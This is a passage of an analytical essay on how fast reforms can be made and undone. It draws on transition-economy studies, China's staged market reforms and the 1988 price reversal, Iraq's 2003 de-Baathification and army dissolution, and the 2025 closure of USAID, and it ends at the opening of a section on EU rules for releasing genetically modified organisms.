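One of his examples shows how an inherited distortion could make rapid reform expensive. At the end of the 1990s, Russian electricity cost about 1 US cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 10 cents in Western and even Central Europe, and aluminium smelters that depended on it supplied the country's third most important export. If the government had raised the price to the world level overnight, creating new jobs for the workers in smelters and similar plants might have taken more investment than the whole economy could supply. But Hellman's winners profited from this kind of gap between domestic and world prices.

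Most growth studies had a flaw that matters for the question of reversal. They estimated that new reforms reduce growth in the year they begin, and then applied the same number with the opposite sign to reforms that a government undid. Undoing a reform therefore appeared to raise growth at once. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, estimated the effect of reversals separately, using 25 countries over about ten years each and an index that runs from 1 (central planning) to 4.3 (a market economy). Allowing for the foreign investment that reform attracts, they found:

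effect on growth = −12.3 × change in index + 3.3 × last year's index

If the index falls, there is an additional term:

8.0 × change in index × last year's index

Raising the index from 2 to 3 therefore lowers growth by about 12 percentage points in the first year and raises it by about 3 points in each later year. Dropping back from 3 to 2 lowers growth by about 12 points on balance (12.3 − 24.0), while dropping from 2 to 1 lowers it by about 4 (12.3 − 16.0), so a country loses more growth by reversing reform the further it has gone. The estimates for the long-run benefit and the extra loss from reversal are statistically significant, but the estimate for the immediate loss from new reform is imprecise and not significant.

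Merlevede and Schoors then simulated an average country under two strategies, a big bang that finishes in about four years and a gradual reform that takes nine. Without a reversal, the big bang does worse at first but overtakes gradual reform in the fifth year. With a reversal in the third year, it falls behind and does not catch up within the nine years they simulated. If the government cares about total output over the transition, gradual reform is better when the chance of a reversal is above roughly 26 to 31 per cent, depending on the year of the reversal. If only output at the end matters, the threshold is between 41 and 52 per cent. The index fell at some point in 12 of the 25 countries, or 48 per cent.

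The simulation, which seems to favour gradual reform, gives both strategies the same chance of reversal, whereas Balcerowicz and Chubais thought that speed would reduce it. It also returns the country to an index of 2 in either case, so the fast reformer, at 3.3, falls much further than the gradual one, at 2.2. A successor might instead repeal the same few measures under either strategy. The 48 per cent is also a loose guide, because it counts any decline in the experts' ratings, however small, and does not show whether fast or slow reformers turned back more often. It is much higher than Hellman's count partly because it covers more years and a broader index.

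Merlevede and Schoors also considered elections. If voters judge a government only by whether it has restored growth, a politician may prefer the big bang, which restores growth sooner in their simulation. In 1993, however, Polish voters removed the reformers even though growth had returned.

In a 2016 study, Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy compared 25 years of reform results. According to a co-author's summary for HumanProgress, big-bang reforms were often chaotic and increased corruption, but countries that adopted extensive reforms early became richer and more democratic, with less impoverishment and a smaller rise in inequality. Its examples are the Czech Republic, which reformed early and kept its reforms; Russia, which began early but then abandoned or reversed some of them; and Ukraine, which reformed gradually. The comparison is limited as evidence that speed prevents reversal. Russia's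 early start did not prevent it from turning back, and if the successful group contains only countries that kept their reforms, their results show the benefits of early reform that lasts but not how likely a fast reform is to last.

Counting studies does not settle the question either. *Radicalism versus Gradualism* (Iwasaki and Suzuki, 2014) reviewed 135 studies from 1989 to 2013 and classed 94 as gradualist, 28 as radical and 13 as neutral. Only 15 of the 135 were econometric. Studies that relied on empirical evidence were more likely than others to favour radical reform, as were authors at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which had promoted it. Only 28 of the 193 authors worked in the region.

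### Why speed is so hard to isolate

The countries that reformed fastest also had other advantages. In early 1990, before most of the reforms had begun, Lipton and Sachs predicted that the most westerly countries would do best. They named East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Yugoslavia, saw poorer prospects for Bulgaria and Romania, and treated the Soviet Union separately. This was a good forecast of the next decade, except for Yugoslavia, which collapsed into war. It rested largely on conditions that existed before any country had chosen how fast to reform. Poland already had private farms on 77 per cent of its arable land, while Soviet agriculture was collective.

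Defenders of fast reform attribute the recession to inherited conditions. Sieroń points out that Finland, which already had a market economy, suffered a similar slump when its trade with the Soviet Union collapsed, and that Hungary suffered about as much as Poland although it had been reforming since 1968. These comparisons are good reasons not to blame speed for the recession, and equally good reasons not to give it all the credit for Poland's recession being short. Slovenia, which reformed gradually, was the only country in the region with a smaller decline than Poland.

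State capacity also varied with speed. Poland kept the same borders and currency, and its ministries could still collect taxes and pay benefits. The government made early retirement and disability pensions easier to get, which must have reduced opposition from people who lost their jobs. By 1994 about 32 per cent of adults received a retirement or disability pension, compared with 18 per cent in the United States. Russia began its reforms within days of becoming an independent state. Officials have to do more in a short time under a fast programme, so the same programme may succeed under a competent state but lead to asset-stripping under a weak one.

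The prospect of EU membership is perhaps the hardest influence to separate from speed. It offered a reward for completing reforms and a penalty for reversing them, whichever party was in office. The eight former communist countries that joined in 2004 included fast reformers such as Poland and Estonia and slower ones such as Hungary and Slovenia. The most useful comparison would be with fast reformers that had no prospect of joining, but there were few. Kyrgyzstan, one of the quicker liberalisers in Central Asia, lost about half its output by 1995, though it was also poorer and more remote, and had depended heavily on Soviet subsidies.

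### A different speed for each reform

János Kornai, the Hungarian economist whose work on shortages had influenced Lipton and Sachs, recommended in 1990 that Hungary end inflation and free its prices quickly but let private ownership grow gradually. Ten years later he thought he had been right about ownership and only partly right about inflation. He also concluded that economists had framed the question badly as a choice between shock therapy and gradualism, because a government can make some changes only in one stroke and must make others in many small steps.

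Freeing prices was easier to reverse than privatisation. The effects of ending price controls show within weeks, and a government that regrets the decision can restore them, though shortages will return. The effects of handing over a factory become clear only after years, when the new owner has invested in it or stripped it, and by then the owner can afford lawyers and newspapers to fight a reversal. Governments therefore had the most to gain from caution in privatisation, but Russia's reformers most wanted to hurry it because they feared that managers would take the property anyway. Poland had some of the same problems, but its stronger courts and ministries allowed it to move slowly.

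## China since 1978: staged reform and its limits

The Chinese Communist Party began to bring back markets in December 1978, two years after Mao Zedong's death. Because the party has never had to win an election, its leaders had less reason than Balcerowicz or Chubais to fear that a successor would undo unfinished reforms. They could therefore try a change, watch the results and then decide on the next step. Qian (2002), in *How Reform Worked in China*, puts economic growth at about 9 per cent a year for the rest of the century. China became the standard example in arguments for gradual reform, although some of its largest changes were not gradual.

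| Change | How it came in | Later fate |
|---|---|---|
| Household farming | Trials in a few counties from the late 1970s, nearly all rural households by 1984 | Kept |
| Dual-track pricing | Whole country within a short time from 1984 | Phased out, mostly by 1993 |
| Plan to free most prices within five years | Announced August 1988 | Withdrawn the same month |
| Freeing of most remaining prices | 1992–93 | Largely kept |
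| Mass layoffs by state enterprises | Concentrated in the years from 1998 | Never reversed |

### Trying a reform in one place first

Under Mao, villagers farmed collectively. In the late 1970s a couple of counties in Anhui and Sichuan, out of more than 2,000 in the country, let households farm for themselves. The harvests were good and other counties followed. About 14 per cent of rural households had switched by 1980, 45 per cent by 1981 and 80 per cent by 1982. The central government officially abandoned collective farming in 1984, by which time more than 98 per cent had switched.

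Qian, Roland and Xu (2005), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, explain why China could begin reform on a small scale and the Soviet Union could not. Chinese counties and provinces were fairly self-contained, each running its own farms and a range of industries. The Soviet Union divided the work among specialised ministries. Eleven of them shared responsibility for farming, and any change in grain production involved at least seven. A Soviet district could not easily try something new on its own, because its tractors, fertiliser and storage all came from separate national bodies. In 1989 the Soviet leadership decided to let farmers lease land for up to 50 years, and it did so across the whole country at once.

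Their model has two similar regions. A good reform raises the output of each region by R/2 a year, and a bad one lowers it by the same amount. Preparing both regions for the reform costs C, and δ is the weight of next year relative to this one. A trial in one region is then better than reform in both if the chance that the reform is good is below

p* = (R + C) ÷ (2R + δC)

If preparation costs nothing, the threshold is one half, because adding the second region immediately is then an even bet. With R at 100, C at 20 and δ at 0.9, the threshold rises to 55 per cent, because waiting may save the cost of preparing the second region for a reform that fails. In the model, a country can drop a bad reform after a year at no cost. Where a full reform is expensive to undo, as in the earlier worked example, a cheap trial is worth running even when the chance of success is above this threshold.

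Self-contained regions also lose the benefits of specialisation. Qian and colleagues think this is why China did worse than the Soviet Union in steel. Soviet output rose from 14.5 to 102 million tonnes in the 20 years to 1967, while China's rose from 13.3 to 61.6 million tonnes in the 20 years to 1989.

### A plan and a market side by side

Dual-track pricing kept the old plan and added a market. A state firm still had to deliver its quota at the plan price, but it could sell anything above the quota at whatever price it could get. In *Reform without Losers*, Lau, Qian and Roland showed that a government can free prices this way without making anyone worse off.

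Suppose a state mine must deliver 100 tonnes of coal to a power station at a plan price of 20 a tonne, and each tonne is worth 70 to the station. The mine could dig another 40 tonnes at a cost of 30 each. A brickworks outside the plan would pay up to 60 a tonne, but under the old rules nobody may sell to it. Once the government allows sales above the quota, the mine and the brickworks agree on a price of 50. The table compares this with freeing all coal prices at once, assuming the market price is again 50.

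| Gain or loss | Dual track | All prices freed |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | 0 | −3,000 |
| Mine | +800 | +3,800 |
| Brickworks | +400 | +400 |
| Total | +1,200 | +1,200 |

Under both methods the mine digs the extra coal, because it bases its decision about the next tonne on the market price. The methods differ only in who pays. Under the dual track, the quota works like a fixed subsidy from the mine to the power station, so the station has no reason to oppose the reform. If the station has an old boiler that gets only 35 of value from a tonne, it can resell that coal for 50. Even a badly designed plan therefore need not waste coal, as long as the government permits resale.

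The scheme depends on somebody enforcing the quota. The mine earns 30 more per tonne by selling to the brickworks instead of the power station, and Murphy and colleagues blamed this kind of diversion for much of the Soviet breakdown. China enforced its quotas well enough to keep the planned part of the economy steady while the rest grew. Qian reports that state grain purchases rose only from 47.8 to 50.5 million tonnes between 1978 and 1988, while the harvest grew by almost a third. Between 1981 and 1989, planned coal deliveries rose from 329 to 427 million tonnes, and coal sold outside the plan rose from 293 to 628 million.

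People who expect the reform can also undermine it, for example by holding back goods until they can sell them freely. *Dual Track Liberalization* finds that, when people anticipate the reform, it is guaranteed to leave no one worse off only if the old system fixed quantities as well as prices, as central planning did.

Economists often cite the dual track as the model of gradual reform. The pricing scheme's effects were gradual, but the government introduced it in every province and sector within a very short time, without first trying it out in a few counties. Qian and colleagues consider this sensible because existing deliveries stayed as they were, so little could go wrong.

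The great weakness of having both controlled and market prices was corruption. If coal had a controlled price of 20 and a market price of 50, an official who allocated it could hand the buyer a gain of 30. Zhou (2019), in *How Deng's Drama Unfolded (Part 2)*, recalls market prices more than ten times the controlled ones. Well-connected people bought at the controlled price and sold at the market price, much like Hellman's early winners in Russia, which infuriated the public.

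### What the trials taught the government

Policy trials became routine after the 1980s. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) reviewed 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted a little over two years. About 46 per cent never became national policy, so the trials were more than a formality. However, in nearly a third of the experiments, the government had set a timetable for national adoption before the trial began.

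A trial is informative only if its sites resemble the rest of the country, and the national planning commission asks for representative sites in its own guidelines. But in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out. Wang and Yang trace almost half of this bias to careers and connections. Officials who took part in a successful trial were 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, and cities whose leaders had more to gain from promotion joined more trials. Ministries assigned 29 per cent more experiments to provinces where their minister had previously worked. They also avoided places with recent unrest, where an unpopular reform would be most likely to fail.

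Local leaders then worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. The trial counties spent about 5 per cent more than usual on the policy area being tested, but other counties made no such effort when the policy reached them.

To find out whether Beijing allowed for these advantages, Wang and Yang looked at trial counties that received windfalls from land sales because of terrain and interest rates rather than the policy. If a county's land revenue doubled during the trial, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Officials apparently gave the policy some of the credit for the money, a conclusion that Wang and Yang kept in the published version of the study (2025). Once policies went national, their effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller than in the trials. Places that resembled the trial sites gained the most, so the method may have tilted national policy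 towards richer regions.

One of the experiments let counties deal directly with their province over money, bypassing the city government in between. It began in richer counties, which grew faster as a result, but it slowed growth when it reached poorer ones. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. The test was large, covering 1,246 counties by the time the government ended it in 2015 without extending it to the whole country.

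Biased trials may still be better than none. China's trials mostly err by approving weak policies, which did less damage in the worked example than rejecting good ones. Wang and Yang did not measure whether the country would have done better by adopting policies nationally from the start. They report that the government formally cancelled few of the failures and usually just let them stop spreading. In practice, the trials mainly gave Beijing a chance to stop expanding a policy, and it seldom used them to reverse one.

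### The price reform of 1988

By 1988 the leadership wanted to end the corruption by closing the gap between plan and market prices, but economists disagreed about how (Nathan 2023, in *Politics*). Wu Jinglian wanted to free prices first and pointed to West Germany, which had done so overnight after the war. Li Yining wanted to make state firms independent first, because firms that bureaucrats still protected would charge more. A government research institute had surveyed the public and warned that people were already so worried about their savings that price reform might set off an inflationary spiral.

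Deng Xiaoping, who at 84 still made the final decisions on policy, acted before the economists had finished. On 22 June he told the visiting president of Ethiopia that China was already storming the pass of price reform and would need five or six years to get through it. In July the government freed the prices of brand-name cigarettes and liquor. A bank run began in the northern city of Harbin on 25 July, and the city's largest department store sold 200 times its usual monthly value of electrical appliances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic Buying Clears Shelves in Chinese City; Inflation Spurs Record Bank Run*.

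In mid-August the party's Politburo approved a plan to free most prices within five years. As soon as the news was out, people all over China rushed to buy goods and withdraw their savings. About ten days later the State Council, China's cabinet, tightened price controls again, shelved new price changes and raised interest rates. A party meeting in September confirmed the retreat.

This reversal was about as quick as one can be, but the government was mostly withdrawing a plan, since few of the price changes had happened yet. The Los Angeles Times' *China's Attempt at Price Reform Hits Roadblock* (1988) reported a vice-premier's statement that September that China had already freed half of all prices. The government did not try to reimpose controls on all of those. We can therefore learn little from this episode about how hard it would have been to restore controls after a real big bang.

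Even so, the retreat was damaging. Official inflation for the year reached 18.5 per cent. The government then restricted credit and investment for three years, growth slowed sharply and reform stopped. Nathan heard Chinese people from many backgrounds criticise Deng openly for the first time. Inflation and corruption were among the grievances behind the protests of 1989, which the army crushed that June, although the protesters also had political demands. Zhou thinks the failed price reform and the crackdown together ended the chance of political reform.

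Zhou blames the panic on years of excessive money creation, which price controls had partly hidden. Weber (2021) blames the propaganda promoting full liberalisation. The two explanations are compatible, since people had money to spend and the announcement gave them a reason to spend it at once. *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* counts the episode as the second time that China prepared a big bang and held back. But the plan allowed five years for the change, and this long timetable may have contributed to the panic. Households that expect prices to rise over several years have a strong reason to stock up at current prices, which they cannot do if prices rise without warning.

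The government tried again in 1992, after Deng toured the south to revive reform, and succeeded. It freed the prices of 648 producer goods and transport services in a single year. By the spring of 1993, the market set prices for 95 per cent of retail goods by value. Inflation climbed to 24 per cent in 1994, higher than in 1988, but the government brought back only some controls on grain and left most prices free. Inflation alone had therefore not made the earlier retreat unavoidable. The later reform probably lasted because less remained to be freed. The plan's share of steel, for example, had fallen from 52 per cent in 1981 to 30 per cent in 1990, so fewer firms and households still depended on the old prices.

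### The layoffs of the 1990s

The state had also run two tracks in employment. From 1980 most new recruits to state firms and offices worked on contracts, while existing staff kept their jobs for life. By Qian's figures, permanent state employment grew from 74.5 million in 1978 to 83.6 million in 1994. Employment outside the state sector quadrupled over the same period.

In the late 1990s the government broke that promise. Many state firms were losing money, and the party decided to sell or close the smaller ones and shrink the rest. State enterprises laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003, according to a 2004 government white paper.

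In *Gradualism and Structural Adjustment in the Chinese Political Economy*, presented in 2026, Xu and Wei call the Chinese path a hybrid of national gradualism and localised shock therapy. Between 1990 and 1997, hardly any province lost more than a tenth of its state jobs in a year. In 1998, provinces with 60.5 per cent of the population lost more than a tenth, and provinces with 16.1 per cent lost more than a fifth. Part of this drop is statistical, because the yearbooks stopped counting workers that year whom firms had already sent home but kept on their books. But the layoffs were real, and they fell most heavily on the old industrial regions, where the largest share of people had worked for the state.

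Xu and Wei also find that regions which lost more state jobs grew more slowly in the long run. This is a correlation, and places full of ageing heavy industry would probably have struggled anyway. Still, it suggests that China postponed some of the harm of fast reform for about 20 years, and that the harm then fell on particular places. Because of the delay, workers laid off in 1998 could look for jobs in a private economy that had barely existed in 1978, although this did little for older workers in towns with one employer.

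The layoffs also show that the dual track leaves nobody worse off only while the old track lasts. The people on it have no guarantee that the government will keep it open once the new economy no longer needs them.

### What could still be undone, and by whom

The years from 1989 to 1991 are a better test of reversibility than the summer of 1988. Leaders who distrusted the market had gained influence, and they controlled the army, the banks and the press. They restored some price controls and attacked private business, but they did not bring back collective farming or abolish the market track. By then, doing so would have meant taking land from nearly every rural household and closing the mines that supplied more than half of the country's coal. In 1980, ending household farming would have affected only about one household in seven. The reform became irreversible without anyone deciding that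 it should, as officials took many steps that were each easy to undo at the time.

The test is imperfect because the leaders may not have wanted to go that far. Nathan writes that even before the crackdown, none of them disputed the broad commitment to economic reform. The private firms that did suffer were still few and had no law to protect them.

One-party rule helped the Chinese Communist Party stage its reforms. The party could enforce quotas and promise later steps without facing an election. Groups that stood to lose had no formal veto of the kind Martinelli and Tommasi describe. This mattered most in the layoffs, which a government facing angry voters might have stopped or softened. But one-party rule does not by itself make reform gradual or successful. The Soviet Communist Party also ruled alone when Mikhail Gorbachev tried to copy Chinese gradualism and failed. Vietnam's communists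 freed prices all at once in 1989 and avoided both hyperinflation and a deep recession, though Weber doubts that China could have done the same, partly because southern Vietnam had been under central planning only since 1976.

The same concentration of power made it harder for the government to learn. Deng could overrule the experts in 1988 because nobody had the power to stop him, and local officials who depended on their superiors for promotion had a strong incentive to report good news. China's leadership had nearly sole control over the direction of reform, but it relied on thousands of local governments to find out what worked. It has since tightened its control over them. The number of new experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and was down by nearly half in 2020, and Wang and Yang attribute part of the decline to ministries taking direct control of their local offices.

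## Dissolving institutions at once: Iraq in 2003 and USAID in 2025

China's leaders mostly kept old institutions running while new ones grew up beside them. In Iraq in 2003, American-led occupiers removed the ruling party's senior members and dissolved the army within a week, before they had a replacement for either. In 2025 the American government closed USAID, its main aid agency, in just over five months. The two cases differ greatly in kind and in stakes. In Iraq, foreign armies had just overthrown a dictatorship and an insurgency followed, whereas USAID was one agency of an elected government at peace. This section compares them only on whether people can restore an organisation after closing it quickly.

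### Two orders in eight days

Paul Bremer reached Baghdad on 12 May 2003 to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, through which the United States and its allies governed Iraq. Four days later he signed the Authority's Order 1, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003). It dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment and banned them from returning. Full members of lower rank also lost their jobs if they worked in the top three layers of management of any ministry, university or public hospital. The order's stated aim was to stop Baathists from returning to power and threatening representative government.

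The Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official review of the war, reports that a ban on the top three ranks would have affected about 5,000 people, and that adding the fourth raised the figure to about 30,000. Supporters of the wider ban argued that privileges such as free housing began at the fourth rank. John Sawers, the British envoy, at first preferred three ranks but admitted that he did not know "the level at which real evil began". He later accepted four.

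Bremer had reasons to hurry. Saddam was still in hiding, and many Iraqis were afraid to work with the occupiers in case the Baath Party came back. The policy was also popular. In a poll that August, more than 94 per cent of Iraqis wanted some or all Baathists removed from office.

The Coalition Provisional Authority's Order 2, *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), followed on 23 May and abolished the defence ministry, the intelligence services and all the armed forces. In a memo four days earlier, Bremer had proposed acting quickly to maintain the momentum of de-Baathification, although he noted that the defence ministry alone had some 400,000 employees. The police kept their jobs because the occupiers needed them to maintain order.

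*Hard Lessons* (SIGIR, 2009), a review by the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, says that Order 2 put about 500,000 men out of work. President Bush had approved a pre-war plan to use the Iraqi army to help stabilise the country. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, learned of the change the day before Bremer signed the order. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, later said that not consulting other departments had been a mistake, but he still defended the decision.

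### Dismiss first or vet first

Several officials warned Bremer about Order 1. *Too Soft* (Salisbury, 2024) quotes a CIA station chief who predicted that the order would drive 30,000 to 50,000 Baathists underground by nightfall, and that the Americans would regret it within six months. Jay Garner, the retired general Bremer was replacing, also asked him to soften the order. Bremer answered that he had his instructions.

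According to the Iraq Inquiry, those instructions were to dismiss people broadly at first and then allow exceptions fairly freely. Tommy Franks, the general who commanded the invasion, had wanted the reverse. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, recalled Franks saying that the occupiers should keep everyone except the obviously bad, vet those they kept, and dismiss any who failed.

Suppose a government must choose between dismissing all 100 party members in a ministry at once and vetting them first, and 20 of them are dangerous. Dismissing everyone removes 80 people wrongly. If each wrongful dismissal does 3 units of harm through lost skill and resentment, the total is 240. Vetting first avoids this harm but gives the 20 dangerous members time to act. It is the better choice unless each of them would do more than 12 units of harm in that time, four times the harm of a wrongful dismissal.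 A government that fears a coup may reasonably expect them to do that much. Granting exceptions quickly also reduces the harm of dismissing everyone, because people return before they have found other work or turned against the government.

In Iraq, exceptions to the order came slowly. The occupiers set up committees in June 2003 to hear appeals, but in August Ryan Crocker, an American diplomat working with Bremer, was still complaining about delays. Some commanders bypassed the order. Raymond Odierno, the American general responsible for Kirkuk province, gave teachers and doctors an amnesty on his own authority.

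The occupiers corrected their policy on army pay faster. Order 2 had promised most dismissed soldiers a single payment, which Bremer's memo put at about a month's wages. Senior Baathists would get nothing, and the order presumed that officers ranked colonel or above were senior Baathists. Former soldiers protested outside American bases. SIGIR reports that in Mosul, Iraqi police killed a demonstrator and 18 American soldiers were wounded in two days of rioting. On 23 June, a month after the order, the occupiers announced more generous payments, including a monthly stipend for long-serving men who were not senior Baathists.

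Payments were the easiest thing to restore, but even they went badly. Bremer's memo had warned that they would be late because the occupiers had no staff lists for the dissolved bodies and no contact with their administrators. One senior officer, who had queued for two weeks without reaching the front, told a British envoy, "if they want to humiliate us, this is the way of doing it".

### Whether there was still an army to dissolve

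Walt Slocombe, who drafted Order 2, argued that the army had disbanded itself. Its soldiers had gone home during the invasion, and looters had wrecked the barracks. Most conscripts were Shia, from Iraq's long-excluded majority, and were unlikely to return under mostly Sunni officers. The army also had 11,000 generals, compared with about 300 in the American army. Kurdish and Shia leaders objected to bringing back Saddam's army in any form.

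Other officials replied that the soldiers had gone but could have been called back. American leaflets had promised no reprisals against Iraqis who laid down their arms, and some American commanders thought the soldiers were at home waiting for instructions. Officers across the country had already begun to re-form units with the help of Iraqi commanders. Kevin Tebbit, the top civil servant at Britain's defence ministry, accepted that the army had disappeared, "but not the 10,000 officers".

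Both sides may be right, since an army can lose its barracks and most of its conscripts and still have officers who know one another and how to command. Order 2 cancelled the Iraqi officers' ranks and cut them off from the state. The plan was to replace the army with a volunteer force of only 40,000, with the first division ready in late 2004 and the third in early 2006. John Kiszely, a British general who arrived in October 2004, found that many of the new commanders were far less competent than their ranks implied.

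Building a new army did have one advantage. The Iraq Inquiry's *Conclusions* on the security forces judge that the new army developed considerably better than the police, whom the occupiers had kept. Robert Fry, another British general, thought the army had avoided flaws that the police carried over from the old regime. The two forces had different work and training, so the comparison cannot show that dissolving the army did more good than harm, but it does show that keeping an institution can also have serious drawbacks.

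### What the orders did to the insurgency

The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the dismissals under Order 1 reduced the supply of administrators and added to the number of unemployed and disaffected people, which fed the insurgency. It thought that stopping at the third rank could have done far less damage. It also found that Order 2 affected the insurgency's development in the long term. David Petraeus, who commanded the American troops in Mosul, told SIGIR that disbanding the army had created tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands, of additional enemies. In 2016, Britain's foreign secretary said that former Baathist officers formed the professional core of Islamic State, Rudaw reported.

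Sawers disagreed about the army, and thought that disbanding it might have made the insurgency worse in some areas but was not its root cause. The evidence on both sides is mostly the judgement of officials and commanders, who could not easily separate anger about the orders from anger about the occupation. The claim that the orders strengthened the insurgency is much better supported than the claim that they started it.

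The effect on the ministries is also disputed. Ricardo Sanchez, the American commander in Iraq, said Order 1 had destroyed the country's capacity to govern. But a RAND study cited by the Iraq Inquiry found that only about 10,000 people left office in the first three months, fewer than the number of senior posts that usually change hands with a new American administration. In an American handover, however, successors are ready to start. In the Iraqi courts, where replacements were available, the occupiers removed 176 of 860 judges and prosecutors and appointed 185 new ones.

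### The attempts to go back

In June 2003 Garner told Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, that the occupation had made three terrible but still reversible mistakes, including the scale of de-Baathification. Rumsfeld replied, "We're not going to go back," according to the journalist Bob Woodward.

The occupiers then gave away the power to do so. In November 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Delegation of Authority Under De-Baathification Order No.1* handed the programme to the Governing Council, a body of Iraqi politicians appointed by the occupiers, who thought Iraqis would understand individual cases better. But the council had put Ahmed Chalabi, a returned exile who wanted a harsher policy, in charge of the commission that ran the programme. The commission had already decided to cancel the exemptions for fourth-rank members and extend the ban to other parts of public life,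 such as the media, and the November document gave both decisions legal force. Bremer later called the transfer a mistake.

He tried to soften the policy in April 2004, saying that it was right but had been badly applied. Teachers benefited most. Schools had dismissed about 12,000 employees, and by late May about 4,600 of them, or 38 per cent, had won their appeals. Many found their jobs already filled. They also had to compete with some 6,000 teachers whom Saddam had dismissed for political reasons and who could now return. In several southern provinces, local political groups blocked the appeals.

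An attempt to bring back former soldiers failed that same year. In the spring, American forces handed security in Fallujah to a brigade of them, but it was gone by September. An openDemocracy article critical of bringing Baathists back describes men who worked with the Americans by day and planned insurgent attacks by night. The brigade's failure does not prove that keeping the army in 2003 would also have failed, because by then these men had spent a year outside the state and an insurgency had begun.

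The occupation ended in June 2004, but its orders stayed in force until Iraqi lawmakers changed them, according to GJPI, a legal project on Iraq. Judges quietly neglected some of them. But de-Baathification had powerful Iraqi supporters, and many Shia politicians sincerely feared that the Baath Party would return. British and American officials worked on a draft law that would have closed the de-Baathification commission within six months and reduced the number of people affected to between 1,200 and 1,500. Parliament passed a weaker reform in January 2008, which British officials expected to be more symbolic than practical. Partly reversing Order 1, which Bremer had issued four days after arriving, took more than four and a half years.

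### Closing USAID

USAID, the US Agency for International Development, had run most American civilian aid since 1961. It had more than 10,000 staff, most of them abroad, and managed about $40 billion in 2023. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid, saying the aid bureaucracy was out of line with American interests.

The administration argued it had to stop the money before it could review how agencies and charities spent it. The State Department said people inside and outside government had little reason to disclose details while funding continued. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused USAID's staff of refusing to cooperate. Lipton and Sachs had similarly distrusted Poland's inherited civil service. Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting effort known as DOGE, acknowledged it would make mistakes but promised to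 correct them quickly. The argument therefore assumed that mistakes would be easy to reverse.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump orders a 90-day pause for review |
| 24 January | The State Department tells most existing projects to stop work |
| 3 February | USAID's headquarters closes to staff, and Rubio becomes acting head |
| 10 March | Rubio announces the cancellation of 83 per cent of programmes |
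| 28 March | The State Department tells Congress that it will take over the remaining work |
| 1 July | USAID stops delivering aid |

As in Iraq, the government stopped nearly everything and then allowed exceptions. Rubio exempted life-saving aid within days, but many charities still could not get their money because the staff who approved payments were on leave or locked out of the system.

The courts restored some money but not the agency. In March the Supreme Court left in place an order to pay about $2 billion for work that contractors and charities had already done. A lower court found that DOGE's part in the closure had probably violated the constitution, but an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold another $4 billion that Congress had approved.

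Congress had recognised USAID as a separate agency in a 1998 law, and critics argued that only Congress could abolish it. But in July 2025 Congress cancelled about 8 billion dollars of foreign aid at the administration's request, sparing 400 million for the main HIV programme. In early 2026 it approved about 50 billion dollars for diplomacy and aid, more than the administration had wanted, but did not re-establish USAID.

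The programmes that the government wanted back are a better test of how hard USAID would be to rebuild than the agency's continued closure, because the administration did not want the agency itself back. In April 2025 the government cancelled emergency food aid in more than a dozen countries, then restored it in at least six of them within days. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which forecasts food shortages, went offline in January 2025 and took about five months to return. Both programmes could resume because other organisations still employed the people who ran them.

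Some of the harm from interrupting aid is permanent, because restoring the money later cannot help people who have already died. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts lasted, though the modeled figure depends on how much of the lost aid other donors or governments replace.

### When staff came back quickly

Elsewhere in the American government, some reversals in 2025 were quick and easy. On 13 February the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, dismissed up to 350 people according to the Associated Press, or fewer than 50 according to the Energy Department. By the AP's count, the agency withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals about a day later. The staff still lived nearby, their jobs were unfilled and their colleagues had not left. Even so, managers had trouble reaching some of them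 because they had lost access to their work email.

Delay made such reversals more expensive. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, asked hundreds of former employees to return in September, after about seven months in which many had received pay without working. It also kept more than half of the some 800 leases it had planned to end. The cost was still modest because the agency had never closed and could give returning staff their old work.

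Court orders to reinstate dismissed employees did not always return them to work. Agencies dismissed about 25,000 recently hired or promoted employees in February 2025, and in March two judges ordered the government to take most of them back. Many agencies put them on paid leave, and higher courts suspended both orders in April. Most of the year's cuts lasted. The government's personnel office reported that about 317,000 people left federal employment in 2025, while 68,000 joined.

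### Why rebuilding costs more than closing

Someone with the authority or power to enforce the decision can usually close an organisation alone, but rebuilding it depends on many people who are free to refuse. Former staff must want to return, lawmakers must provide money, and outside partners must agree to new contracts. Bremer could dismiss Iraq's teachers by signing an order himself, but he needed appeal committees, Chalabi's commission and local politicians to bring them back.

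Staff are hard to replace because much of their knowledge is the practical kind that Murrell described. An aid agency, for example, depends on local employees who know which clinic has a working refrigerator and which road floods in spring. They have to find other work soon after their pay stops, and each person who returns is less useful if the rest of the team has left.

Lost records slow even a well-funded reversal, as the occupiers found when they tried to pay Iraqi soldiers without a staff list. Some information cannot be recovered at all. USAID had paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which measured child deaths, births and disease in about 90 countries over four decades. The Gates Foundation later paid to keep part of the programme going, but nobody can conduct a survey for a year that has passed.

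Broken contracts also harm organisations that the government never meant to close. When payments stop, a small charity may have to dismiss its nurses and give up its building within weeks. If the government changes its mind, it must find a new partner or wait for the old one to rebuild. Partners who waited months for payment may ask for more money in advance or decline the work. In Iraq the damage to trust was more dangerous. Soldiers who had obeyed the leaflets and gone home lost their ranks and salaries, and had good reason to doubt later American promises.

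## Genetically modified organisms and gene drives: staged release written into law

The officials who closed USAID expected to correct their mistakes quickly, but European lawmakers did not make that assumption when they wrote rules for genetically modified organisms. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) warns that living organisms may reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. Under the directive, developers should therefore justify each larger release with results from a smaller one.

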